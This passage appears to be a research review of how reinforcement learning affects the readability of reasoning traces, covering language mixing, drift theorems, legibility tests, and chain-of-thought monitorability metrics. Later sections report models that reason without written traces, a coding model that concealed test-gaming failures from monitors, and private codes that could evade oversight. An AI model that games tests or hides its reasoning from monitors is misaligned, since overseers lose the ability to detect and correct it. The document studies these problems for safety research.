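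The score fell on the translated test as well as on the Japanese ones, so Jinnai attributes the decline to a training mixture dominated by mathematics and code. That is plausible, but it also means that we can't tell from this study how much the Japanese traces themselves affected accuracy. Measuring that would require a second model with identical training but English traces. The comparison on mathematics may even overstate the Japanese model's relative performance, because Jinnai limited outputs to 4,096 tokens during testing and had trained only the Japanese model to stay within about that length. The other two models' long English traces could easily have run out of space on hard problems.

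### The cost of a weak language and the cost of a ban on mixing

These experiments measure two different losses of accuracy. A model reasons less well in some languages than in others, and a rule against mixing languages stops it from borrowing a word or phrase from another language. Accuracy might fall for both reasons when the model reasons in Thai, but only for the second when it reasons in English.

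In Li and colleagues' results, the stronger language on its own did slightly better than free mixing on both sets of questions. On MATH-500, the model scored 92.6% in English with practically no mixing and 90.6% in Chinese with free mixing. Blocking English lowered the Chinese score by 5.6 points, to about 85%. On the examination questions, the model did best in Chinese alone, less well in Chinese with free mixing, and worst in English. The drop on MATH-500 therefore shows that a Chinese trace benefits from borrowing English on problems where English is the stronger language, but not that mixing is better than plain English.

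The probe results are weak evidence that mixing languages can itself help. On the exam questions, probe-guided mixing did better than Chinese alone, and two thirds of the probe's interventions favored English. The evidence is weak because probe-guided mixing beat free mixing by less than one question per test.

The studies of whole traces in French, Thai or Japanese mainly measure how weak the models are in those languages. Mistral's model was already uneven across languages, and the models in Qi and colleagues' study switched from reasoning in English or Chinese to languages they had rarely reasoned in. The natural remedy is more training in the language. Jinnai's model, which had extra pretraining, seems to have lost much less accuracy than the models Qi and colleagues steered with a single sentence, although the two studies used different models and tests.

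DeepSeek's comparison remains the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much a ban on mixing languages reduces accuracy, because both runs trained the same model and most of the words were in the target language either way. The scores of DeepSeek-R1's successive checkpoints can't provide this measurement, since those models differ in much more than language. A proper experiment would need four runs, with and without a language reward in both a strong language and a weak one. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to expect little or no loss of accuracy when a model reasons in its best language, and a considerable loss on hard problems in a language it has seldom reasoned in.

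### Language drift

A trace can stay in English throughout and still become hard to follow, because words lose their usual meanings or grammar breaks down. Researchers call this language drift. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, Saarland University, October 2026) gives a mild example from a small model. The question is about a dog groomer who charges $100, with a 30% discount. The trace uses "the cost of the dog" to mean the $100 cost of grooming it, then subtracts the discount and correctly concludes that the grooming costs $70.

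Sullivan and Koller define drift as a distance from human language. Let $x$ be a question, $z$ a trace and $y$ an answer. Let $P$ be the distribution of traces and answers that people would write, and $\pi$ the distribution that the model writes. The drift is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The KL divergence here is the average, over what people would write, of the logarithm of the ratio of the human probability to the model's. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, grows as the model gives less probability to things that people write, and is infinite if the model gives any of them zero probability. Nobody can calculate it because nobody knows $P$, but its definition is precise enough to use in proofs.

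In their first theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers permits unlimited drift. They treat a training run as a series of checkpoints whose average reward never falls. They then imagine a model that always writes the trace a person would be least likely to write, then gives the right answer. Blending more of this model into the original never lowers the reward but increases the drift without limit.

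The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning limits how far the model's traces can drift from human language. Here no checkpoint may fit the example data worse than earlier ones did, and the examples include traces. The model therefore has to keep giving some probability to those traces, which are a fixed distance from human language.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that both results are about what training allows. Reinforcement learning need not follow the path in the proof, and a particular supervised run may drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run. The ceiling also may not be much of a constraint in practice, because it depends on the largest ratio, over all possible outputs, between how likely a person is to write an output and how likely that output is to appear in the examples. For long outputs, that ratio could be extremely large.

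### Drift in three small models

Sullivan and Koller hypothesized that drift depends on whether the base model can already solve the task. If it can some of the time, reinforcement learning only has to make its existing behavior more reliable, which they call sharpening. If it can't, the model has to find new behavior, and they expected new ways of writing to appear along with new ways of solving the problem.

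They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, once with supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's written solutions and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They repeated each run with five random seeds. GSM8K is easy for current models, but it was hard enough for these three that it could stand in for a new task.

After answering a question, the base models invented and answered another, and the program scored only the last answer. This behavior helped to separate sharpening from discovery. Qwen's last answer was right 20% of the time, but in another 41% of cases its first answer was right and a later one replaced it. Qwen could reach 61% by learning only to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had much less to gain from stopping.

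| Model | Right at first or last answer, before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The last column compares how well other small models could guess the answer from part of a trace after reinforcement learning and after supervised training. A negative number means the traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning. This was true of the traces from Llama and Gemma, but not of those from Qwen, which mostly got better at what it could already do. The results were nearly the same when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints of similar accuracy, so the lower accuracy of Llama and Gemma after reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain them.

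The researchers then had models read traces from other runs of the same model and method. For Llama and Gemma, the runs trained by reinforcement learning were worse at reading one another's traces than the supervised runs were, which suggests that each had changed in a different way. For Qwen, the supervised runs were worse at this.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they cover only three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than how new the task was to it. The measure is also relative to supervised training, which taught the models to imitate solutions written by people and so would have made them easier to follow even if reinforcement learning had changed nothing. The readers were models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, which may struggle with traces that a person would find merely clumsy. Most of the printed examples from Llama are like this, wordy and repetitive but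 understandable.

### Whether a limit on drift limits the reward

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem is the most relevant to whether readable reasoning has to reduce accuracy. According to the theorem, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher average reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers will have to accept more and more drift to keep improving models with reinforcement learning.

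The theorem is correct, but it depends on a feature of the drift measure that has little to do with readability. The measure covers the answer as well as the trace, and it splits exactly into a part for each:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x))\big]}_{\text{traces}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,\,z \sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x,z))\big]}_{\text{answers}}$$

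To get the highest possible reward, a model must never give a wrong answer. People sometimes write wrong answers, so such a model gives zero probability to some of what people write, and its drift is infinite whatever its traces look like.

Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time and otherwise all give the same wrong answer. Suppose also that a model writes the same traces as people, in the same proportions, but answers correctly more often. Then the first part of the drift is zero, and the second depends only on the model's accuracy.

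| Model's accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |

A limit of 0.60 would restrict the reward, but only by capping accuracy at 99.99%. No trace in this example is harder to read than one written by a person. If the measure covered only traces, the theorem would fail here, because the model could get arbitrarily close to a perfect score with no drift.

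Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts as language drift. They give the example of a task that people can't solve, where human traces lead to wrong answers. If a model kept writing those traces but followed them with right answers, the traces could no longer have their original meaning.

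They are right that a model can't solve such a problem honestly while reasoning just as people do, but it could write a better trace in ordinary language. Drift can be high because the ideas are unusual, even when the language isn't. Suppose that 1% of people solve a problem, all with the same clear argument, and the rest make the same mistake. A model that writes the clear argument 99% of the time has a drift of 4.5, over four times the highest figure in the table, although anyone who could follow the successful people could follow the model.

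Sullivan and Koller also say that they haven't established how steeply reward rises with drift, or how much reward a model would lose by keeping its reasoning readable. They say this probably depends on the task, and that some tasks may need very little drift. Their experiments don't test the theorem, but they plan to add some that do. They mention that the theorem might explain DeepSeek's language reward, but they also doubt that language mixing is drift in their sense, since bilingual people mix languages too. The claim that progress requires traces to become less and less readable is therefore still a conjecture.

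### Whether odd wording does any work

Larger models have produced much stranger text. Sullivan and Koller quote a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, from an evaluation by the testing organization METR, that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." Removing such text will reduce accuracy if it helps the model solve problems, but if it is useless, a developer can discourage it without reducing accuracy, at least in principle.

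The main evidence that illegible reasoning helps accuracy is a 2025 study by Jose, which Sullivan and Koller discuss. Jose found illegible passages in the traces of several reasoning models, and accuracy fell considerably when he removed them. Sullivan and Koller also mention that Zhu and colleagues compressed text until people couldn't read it and found that models could still use it nearly as well. Compressed wording is useful when a developer penalizes length or a model is running out of space.

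Other researchers think most odd wording is a useless by-product of training. Because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, it can reinforce a word that contributed nothing but happened to appear mostly in correct rollouts. The word might be penalized as much in another group, but the reward doesn't favor normal English, so the wording can drift far from it over thousands of updates. These researchers also point to traces in which a model repeats one phrase many times before continuing with the problem, which would be a very inefficient way to calculate anything. They note that models from other companies solve equally hard problems in much plainer English.

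That last argument is weaker than it looks because companies rarely disclose whether they have trained their models' traces to be readable, either directly or by fine-tuning on tidy traces from an earlier model. If they have, the plain English doesn't show what reinforcement learning would produce without that training. OpenAI's o3, well known for its strange vocabulary, gives mixed evidence. Much of the repetition in its traces seems to have come from the final safety training, but some words had already taken on new meanings before that.

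Jose's removal test has a weakness too. Deleting a passage leaves a gap in the trace, which could lower accuracy even if the passage was useless. The passage might also have contained a necessary step that plain English would have conveyed just as well. A better test would rewrite each odd passage in plain English and let the model continue from there. If accuracy held up, the odd wording would have been unnecessary, even if the model needed the step it expressed.

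Sullivan and Koller's small models provide a little evidence on this. The models did use their traces, since replacing a trace with one of similar length from another problem made the original answer much less likely. But separate runs drifted in different directions. If some odd way of writing worked better than English on these problems, the runs would probably all have moved toward it. Their divergence suggests that the odd wording was either useless residue or something like private abbreviations, which ordinary words could replace. This makes it more likely that readable wording would have reduced accuracy only slightly on these simple problems, but it doesn't rule out that a frontier model has found something better than English.

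### Staying close to a reference model

GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model is a general restraint on drift. With the penalty, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from Sullivan and Koller's. It averages over what the model itself writes, so it is large when the model often writes things that the reference model would rarely write.

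In theory, even a weak penalty of this kind should keep the wording stable. The distribution that maximizes the expression above multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. All correct outputs earn the same reward, so they get the same multiplier and their proportions relative to each other don't change. The table shows this for a reference model that solves a problem 10% of the time, usually in plain wording.

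| Output | Reference model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain wording | 8% | 36.1% | 80.0% |
| Correct, odd wording | 2% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| Wrong | 90% | 54.9% | 0.04% |

A strong penalty reduces accuracy a great deal, while a weak one reduces it very little. With either penalty, plain wording remains four times as common as odd wording among the correct outputs. Without a penalty, every split between plain and odd wording gets the same reward. In this idealized case, a weak penalty is therefore enough to keep the wording readable with almost no loss of accuracy.

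Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and noise can easily outweigh a weak penalty. Suppose the model gives an odd word a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gives it 0.001. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.2, so if $\beta$ is 0.001, the word adds about 0.006 to the penalty. The advantage of a correct rollout is typically around 1. A few rollouts that contain the word and happen to be correct can therefore outweigh the penalty for a long time.

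A stronger penalty would keep the wording more stable, but it would also restrict the new ways of solving problems that training is meant to find. DeepSeek compromised by keeping the penalty small and periodically resetting the reference model, which still discouraged sudden changes. However, this limits how fast the wording drifts, but not how far. Once an odd habit is part of the reference model, the penalty discourages a return to plain English. A developer who cares mainly about readable traces might do better to keep the reference model fixed at the end of the initial supervised training, when the traces are tidiest, and accept slower progress.

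Mistral removed the penalty altogether because it found that the model moved far from the reference model anyway, and it judged that running a second copy for the comparison wasn't worth the compute. Neither company compared the readability of traces trained with and without the penalty. Mistral kept its format rules and its bonus for consistent language, but these do little to prevent drift within a language, because a classifier would presumably label "Ear illusions" as English.

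## Checking whether a trace is readable and informative

A high language reward is poor evidence that anyone can follow a trace, because text can be in English and still be hard to understand. In order of increasing effort, a developer can measure the language of the text, have a strong model grade it, test whether a weaker model can use it, or ask people to read it. The checks that take less effort can run on every checkpoint and the others on a sample.

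### Share of text in the target language

This measure shows whether someone who knows only one language could recognize the words. A developer can apply it with the line-by-line check from Progressive Code-Switching, but with a different language detector from the one in the reward, because the model may have learned to produce text that the reward's detector misclassifies.

The average share of lines in the intended language can hide unreadable traces. If 2% of lines are in Chinese, every 50-line trace could have one stray line, or one trace in 50 could be entirely in Chinese. A reader who doesn't know Chinese can skip a stray line but can't follow a trace written entirely in Chinese, so the developer should also count the traces that fall below some minimum share. The measure doesn't detect strange wording within a language, missing steps or mistakes.

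### Scores from a judging model

A language model can grade traces for qualities that a detector misses. In *Monitorability is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Luna rate each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. A trace gets 4 for legibility if a person could understand all of it unaided, and 4 for coverage if it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The researchers combined the ratings with a geometric mean, which keeps a clear trace that omits most of the working from scoring well. A trace with 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage scores 2, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5.

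Scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 3.79 on GPQA Diamond and still averaged 3.48 after 200 steps of training with a length penalty. Anwar and colleagues also took the lowest score among four traces for each question and averaged these across questions, which helps to find occasional bad traces that a mean over all traces would hide.

Judges can mistake stock phrases for reasoning, as the experiments on verifiers showed. A strong judge may also fill in a missing step where a person would get stuck, so the developer should compare the judge with people on a small sample. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* describes such a check for a judge that counted how often a trace abandons an approach. Two people labelled 60 traces, 20 of which they both read. The judge ranked traces much as the people did (a rank correlation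 of 0.72, where 1 means identical order), but it seldom gave the same count. This suggests using a judge to compare checkpoints, with the same prompt each time, and giving little weight to the absolute score.

### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

If a trace explains a solution well, part of it should help a weaker model finish the problem. The legibility study turns this idea into a test:

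1. Collect traces that reach the right answer, and split them into sentences.
2. Cut each trace after every third sentence.
3. Give the weaker model the question and the partial trace, and let it continue for up to 1,024 tokens. If it gives no answer, prompt it for one.
4. Average its accuracy over all the cuts.

Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The table shows made-up results for three traces that all end in 47.

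| Trace | First 25% | First 50% | First 75% | All | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out 33, 20 and 6 in turn, then combines them | 20% | 40% | 90% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Discusses possible methods, then does the whole calculation at the end | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% | 32.5% |
| Gives 47 at once, then checks it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test rightly scores the step-by-step trace higher than the one that leaves the work to the end. But the trace that starts with the answer gets a perfect score, even though the weaker model only has to copy the answer.

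The study deals with this in two ways. It separately scores how evenly the points at which the weaker model first succeeds are spread along the traces. This score is zero if the weaker model always succeeds at the first cut. The study also repeats the test using only the text before the correct answer first appears. The resulting rankings of models had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original ones, so early answers didn't explain most of the differences.

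The test takes much more compute than using a judge. A 300-sentence trace requires 100 continuations from each weaker model. Running the weaker model without a trace is also useful, because a trace shouldn't get credit for problems the model can already solve.

### How 12 reasoning models compare

The researchers applied the test to 12 open models, using 84,396 traces on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. In the table, 1 is the best rank, and the shortest traces rank first for brevity.

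| Model | Accuracy (%) | Brevity | Help to a weaker model | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 68 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Magistral Small | 62 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
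| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

According to the paper's abstract, the best-performing models rank lowest for helping a weaker model. That fits the two GPT-OSS models, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are nearly as accurate and rank first and third. The correlation between accuracy and help is only −0.39. Rewards for format and consistent language don't seem to determine how much a model helps either, since Mistral and DeepSeek both used them and their models rank at opposite ends.

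Length matters more. Longer traces tend to help the weaker model more, with a correlation of 0.68, but the design may exaggerate this because it cuts traces by percentage. At the halfway point, the weaker model has seen about 2,900 tokens of an average trace from OpenReasoning-32B but only about 340 from Gemma-3-12B. When the researchers adjusted for length, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the old one, so length doesn't fully explain the ranking. Still, a developer who compares checkpoints with different trace lengths should also cut the traces at equal numbers of tokens.

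The study also tested whether these traces are easier to check. A small model read complete traces, some with planted errors, and judged whether they were correct. In mathematics, it wrongly flagged fewer correct traces from models that ranked higher for help. The correlation between help and the share of flagged traces that really were wrong was 0.90. In graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for length. A small model can redo a sum, but it can't tell from the trace whether a claim about chemistry is true. The test is therefore most useful when the reader can verify each step unaided. Ordinary reward models can't replace it, because their scores barely correlated with how much a trace helped.

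### Asking people to read traces

Weak models may be able to follow traces that people find tiring, and the legibility study did not test how well people understood its traces. If traces are meant for users, only tests with people can show whether they are readable. An average OpenReasoning-32B trace is about 4,300 words, which takes nearly 20 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a developer may have time to check only a few dozen.

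Asking readers whether a trace is clear mostly measures how fluent it is. A better test is to remove the final answer and have readers predict it, or to plant an error and have them find it. One useful way to plant an error, taken from the legibility study, is to have a larger model put a wrong result in the middle of the trace and carry it through to the end with as few edits as possible, keeping the length within 15% of the original. The developer should mix traces from different checkpoints without labelling them, and have at least two people read some of the same traces to see how far they agree.

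Even careful readers can miss a great deal if they judge a trace only by its own text.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often a plausible trace fails to support its answer. They used iGSM, a set of computer-generated grade-school word problems, because a program can check every step of a solution. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They then tested it on problems of up to 23 operations.

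In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), and each salt marsh has 21 manatees, three more than the number of ilea per manatee. Each manatee also has 21 salivary glands, the same as the number of manatees per marsh. To find the organs per manatee, the model should add ilea and salivary glands. If it adds ilea and manatees instead, the step makes no sense, but the arithmetic is right and the answer is still correct because the numbers of manatees and salivary glands are equal.

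| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Invalid traces that look sound on their own | 95.0% | 78.1% | 51.2% |

The last two rows are shares of the row above. A trace looks sound on its own if it is well formed, uses only quantities it has defined and contains no arithmetic errors. A reader would have to compare it with the problem to find the fault. On the hardest problems, about one in six correct answers came with such a trace.

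The 31.6% probably overstates how often the reasoning failed, because it includes harmless slips like the one with the manatees. It also includes some lucky answers, since all arithmetic in iGSM wraps around at 23 and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. Still, the trend is clear, and it arose without any reward that could have pulled the traces away from valid reasoning. A developer who checks traces only on familiar problems may overestimate how reliable they are on harder ones.

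In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in the first 10% of sentences of each training trace. The model learned to write a scrambled opening followed by normal sentences. None of its traces were valid, yet it scored 60.1% on the hardest problems, compared with 58.0% for the original model. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, it scored 75% on problems with 15 operations, compared with 98.8% for the original model and 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. So a trace can help a model even when people can't read parts of it, and accuracy alone won't show whether the trace is readable.

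A model trained on traces from other problems still answered 82% of questions correctly within the range it was trained on, compared with 88% for the model trained without traces. Most of these problems were short enough to solve without written working, and the irrelevant traces only lowered accuracy.

Kambhampati, who criticized the practice of treating DeepSeek's traces as records of reasoning, co-wrote the study. The results support part of his criticism, but the researchers say they did not measure whether the traces misreport how the model reached its answers.

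### Whether important steps look important

A reader also has to judge which parts of a trace mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a geometry problem. The model writes that it may have made a mistake in setting up the problem, and later that it may have misplaced a point. The two steps look similar, but the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

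To measure this, the researchers stopped a trace before each step and had the model finish it 50 times. If $V_t$ is the share of these continuations that reach the original answer when the trace stops just before step $t$, the importance of the step is

$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

They counted a step as consequential if it probably changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. They tested three Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics problems and found that such steps were fairly rare. They then asked other language models to find the consequential steps from the text. Capable judges did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the best result possible given the measurement noise. Training a judge for the task helped a lot with traces that ended in wrong answers, but much less with those that ended in right ones.

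A step can be necessary and still score low on this measure. In the example about multiples, suppose the model always begins by counting the multiples of 3. Stopping the trace before that step changes nothing, because the model will write it again, so its importance is zero even though the solution depends on it. The same problem affects another of the paper's conclusions. With reasoning turned on, the smallest model was more likely than not to succeed from the first step in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with reasoning turned off. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the continuations contain reasoning too, so the result may only mean that the model could reach the answer through many different lines of reasoning.

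*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) avoids this difficulty by deleting steps. A step counts as important if the model can't reach the correct answer without it. A small set of steps was usually enough to reach the answer. The researchers could not identify these steps accurately from the text, but they could from the model's activations. Two different definitions of importance therefore suggest that readers may misjudge which steps matter if they rely on the text alone.

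A model may keep writing its trace after it has settled on an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the activations of nine models to estimate when each had committed to the correct answer, then compared this with when the answer first appeared in the trace. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they classified, 58.0% came after the model's internal estimate had stabilized, while the trace continued as if the question were still open. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed accuracy. The measure is rough because a model can lean toward an answer before it has finished checking it. Agreement also varied widely by task, from 91% for one model on a logic test to 4% for another on a planning test.

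### Measuring monitorability

An overseer doesn't need a complete record of the model's reasoning, only enough evidence to detect a particular kind of behavior. A common way to measure this is to add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and see whether a monitor can tell from the trace when the hint influenced the model. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* combines two rates into one score:

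$$\text{monitorability} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

If the monitor detects 80% of the influenced responses and correctly clears 90% of the others, the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing. OpenAI has released most of the test data and the scoring code, so other developers can run the tests on their own checkpoints. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the release.

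It is hard to know which responses the hint influenced. Suppose a model answers C to 40 of 100 questions without a hint, and to 80 when the hint suggests C. The hint caused at least 40 of those 80 answers, but nobody can tell which ones. If it caused exactly 40 and the monitor flags 48 of the 80, the flagged answers might include all 40 that the hint caused, for a detection rate of 100%. They might instead include only 8 of those and all 40 that the model would have given anyway, for a rate of 20%.

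Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to be Monitored*, prove that the usual score is the optimistic end of this range, and they propose reporting both ends. Which end is used can reverse a conclusion. After one kind of training, a small Qwen model's score on a set of logic questions rose 12.45 points on the optimistic measure and fell 6.22 points on the pessimistic one.

### How reinforcement learning changes monitorability

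Earlier studies had found that monitorability often improves early in reinforcement learning even though the reward does not target it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general this is. They trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, using GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format only, and varied the training questions between runs. The table shows the change in the monitorability score, averaged over the two models.

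| Training questions | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because they use the best checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores will usually be above the starting point. The differences between rows are more informative. Training on instructions, such as limits on the form of a response, helped most at first, and training on a mixture of all types kept improving the scores for longest. Training only on mathematics produced an early gain that was later partly lost.

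The correlation between accuracy and monitorability was positive or negative depending on the model and the subject. Training the smaller model only on instructions made it more monitorable but considerably worse at its tasks.

Some choices that improve accuracy may reduce monitorability. When Xiong and colleagues raised the smaller model's output limit in mathematics training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, accuracy rose slightly but average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. DeepSeek and Mistral both raised their output limits during training, and Mistral also moved toward harder problems. Results from one small model can't establish that these choices made DeepSeek's and Mistral's traces less informative, but they are a good reason to measure monitorability.

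The researchers also warn that the score could give a "false sense of monitorability." As the score rose, the models' answers attended more to the question and less to the trace. The hint is part of the question, so a model could mention it more often without relying more on its written reasoning. To check whether the models relied on the trace, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of it and tested whether the final answer changed too. The results matched the monitorability score closely for the larger model but less consistently for the smaller one.

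### Training for monitorability directly

Anwar and colleagues tried to make traces more informative with an additional stage of training. Their reward measures how much a trace helps to predict the output that follows it. For each question, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The reward for trace $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability of writing output $i$ after its own trace, $\bar{p}_i$ is the average of its probabilities of writing that same output after each of the traces, and $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are two traces and the output is the single token "B". If the model gives B a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other one, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If B is equally likely after both traces, the reward is zero, because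 the trace makes no difference to the prediction.

This reward alone could encourage a private code in which an arbitrary phrase comes to mean B. The researchers therefore penalize changes in the output the model gives after a particular trace, which discourages the model from assigning new meanings to words. They also cap the reward for traces that are already informative, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. The method needs no monitor or examples of bad behavior.

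The extra stage was tested on the version of GPT-OSS-120B that had become less monitorable after training for short traces. On GPQA Diamond, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the lost score on MMLU-Pro and 24% on AIME. The original loss was only about 0.3 points on the four-point scale, so the absolute gains were small.

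The effect was larger on a coding model that had learned to conceal its failures. Before the extra training, a monitor reading the model's traces detected 1.4% of the solutions that passed the visible tests without solving the problem. Afterwards it detected 37.4%, still missing most of them, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer traces instead brought detection to only 3.9%, so the gain didn't come from length alone.

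Fu and colleagues trained models more directly to describe how a hint or other added information affected them. They compared three methods, including reinforcement learning with a judge's ratings as the reward, and all three generally improved both the optimistic and the pessimistic scores. They targeted particular kinds of influence, whereas Anwar and colleagues rewarded any information that helps predict the output, even if an overseer has no use for it. Both results suggest that developers can train for informative traces instead of hoping that training for accuracy produces them.

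### Reasoning that does not appear in the trace

All these methods depend on the model doing at least some of its reasoning in writing, and recent models need less written reasoning. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong contest students about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model AISI had tested could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The times are estimates of how hard the problems are. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

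OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies some causes. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without a trace, and some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. In March 2026, however, OpenAI had reported that this control fell quickly with more training after pretraining. The effect of reinforcement learning on control therefore seems to depend on the model and the training. The link with pretraining is more worrying for developers who rely on traces, because better text prediction is the main purpose of pretraining and they are unlikely to give it up.

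OpenAI calls both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still do so. But direct tests support the same conclusion. The system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's traces contained less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of earlier models.

A reward for readable text can't do much about this, because it affects only what the model writes. A model that can find the answer without a trace can earn the full language and format rewards with a few clear sentences that have little to do with how it found the answer. The trace is more likely to be informative when the model needs it. In the iGSM experiments, the model already needed its trace at 15 operations, where the one trained without traces did far worse.

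A developer can look for the same difference by running a model on each set of test questions with reasoning turned off. If accuracy hardly changes, the traces for those questions may be readable, but they are weak evidence of how the model reached its answers.

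## Choosing which text to make readable: trace, answer or summary

Users and overseers can read different texts. A developer can reward the trace itself for being readable, as DeepSeek and Mistral did by rewarding consistent language. The developer can also leave the trace alone and train only the answer to be clear, or keep the raw trace and have a model summarize it for users.

### Rewarding the trace

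A readable trace helps everyone who can see it, and there is no second text that might contradict it. This matters most for models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Magistral Small, because anyone who runs them can see the traces.

Making the trace readable reduces accuracy somewhat, probably only a little in the model's best language and more on hard problems in a language it has rarely reasoned in. The design fails when a trace satisfies the readability measure without being readable, as when a Thai trace passed M-Thinker's language check while mixing in Chinese and English.

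### Training only the answer

The verifiers for the Arabic model Jais 3, for example, check only the answer. This design suits people who want a solution and don't mind how the model found it. Overseers may prefer it too, because it doesn't reward the model for tidying the trace they read.

The drawback is that users may be unable to check the reasoning, and nothing prevents the trace from becoming harder for overseers to read too. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 was "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models and contained more jargon.

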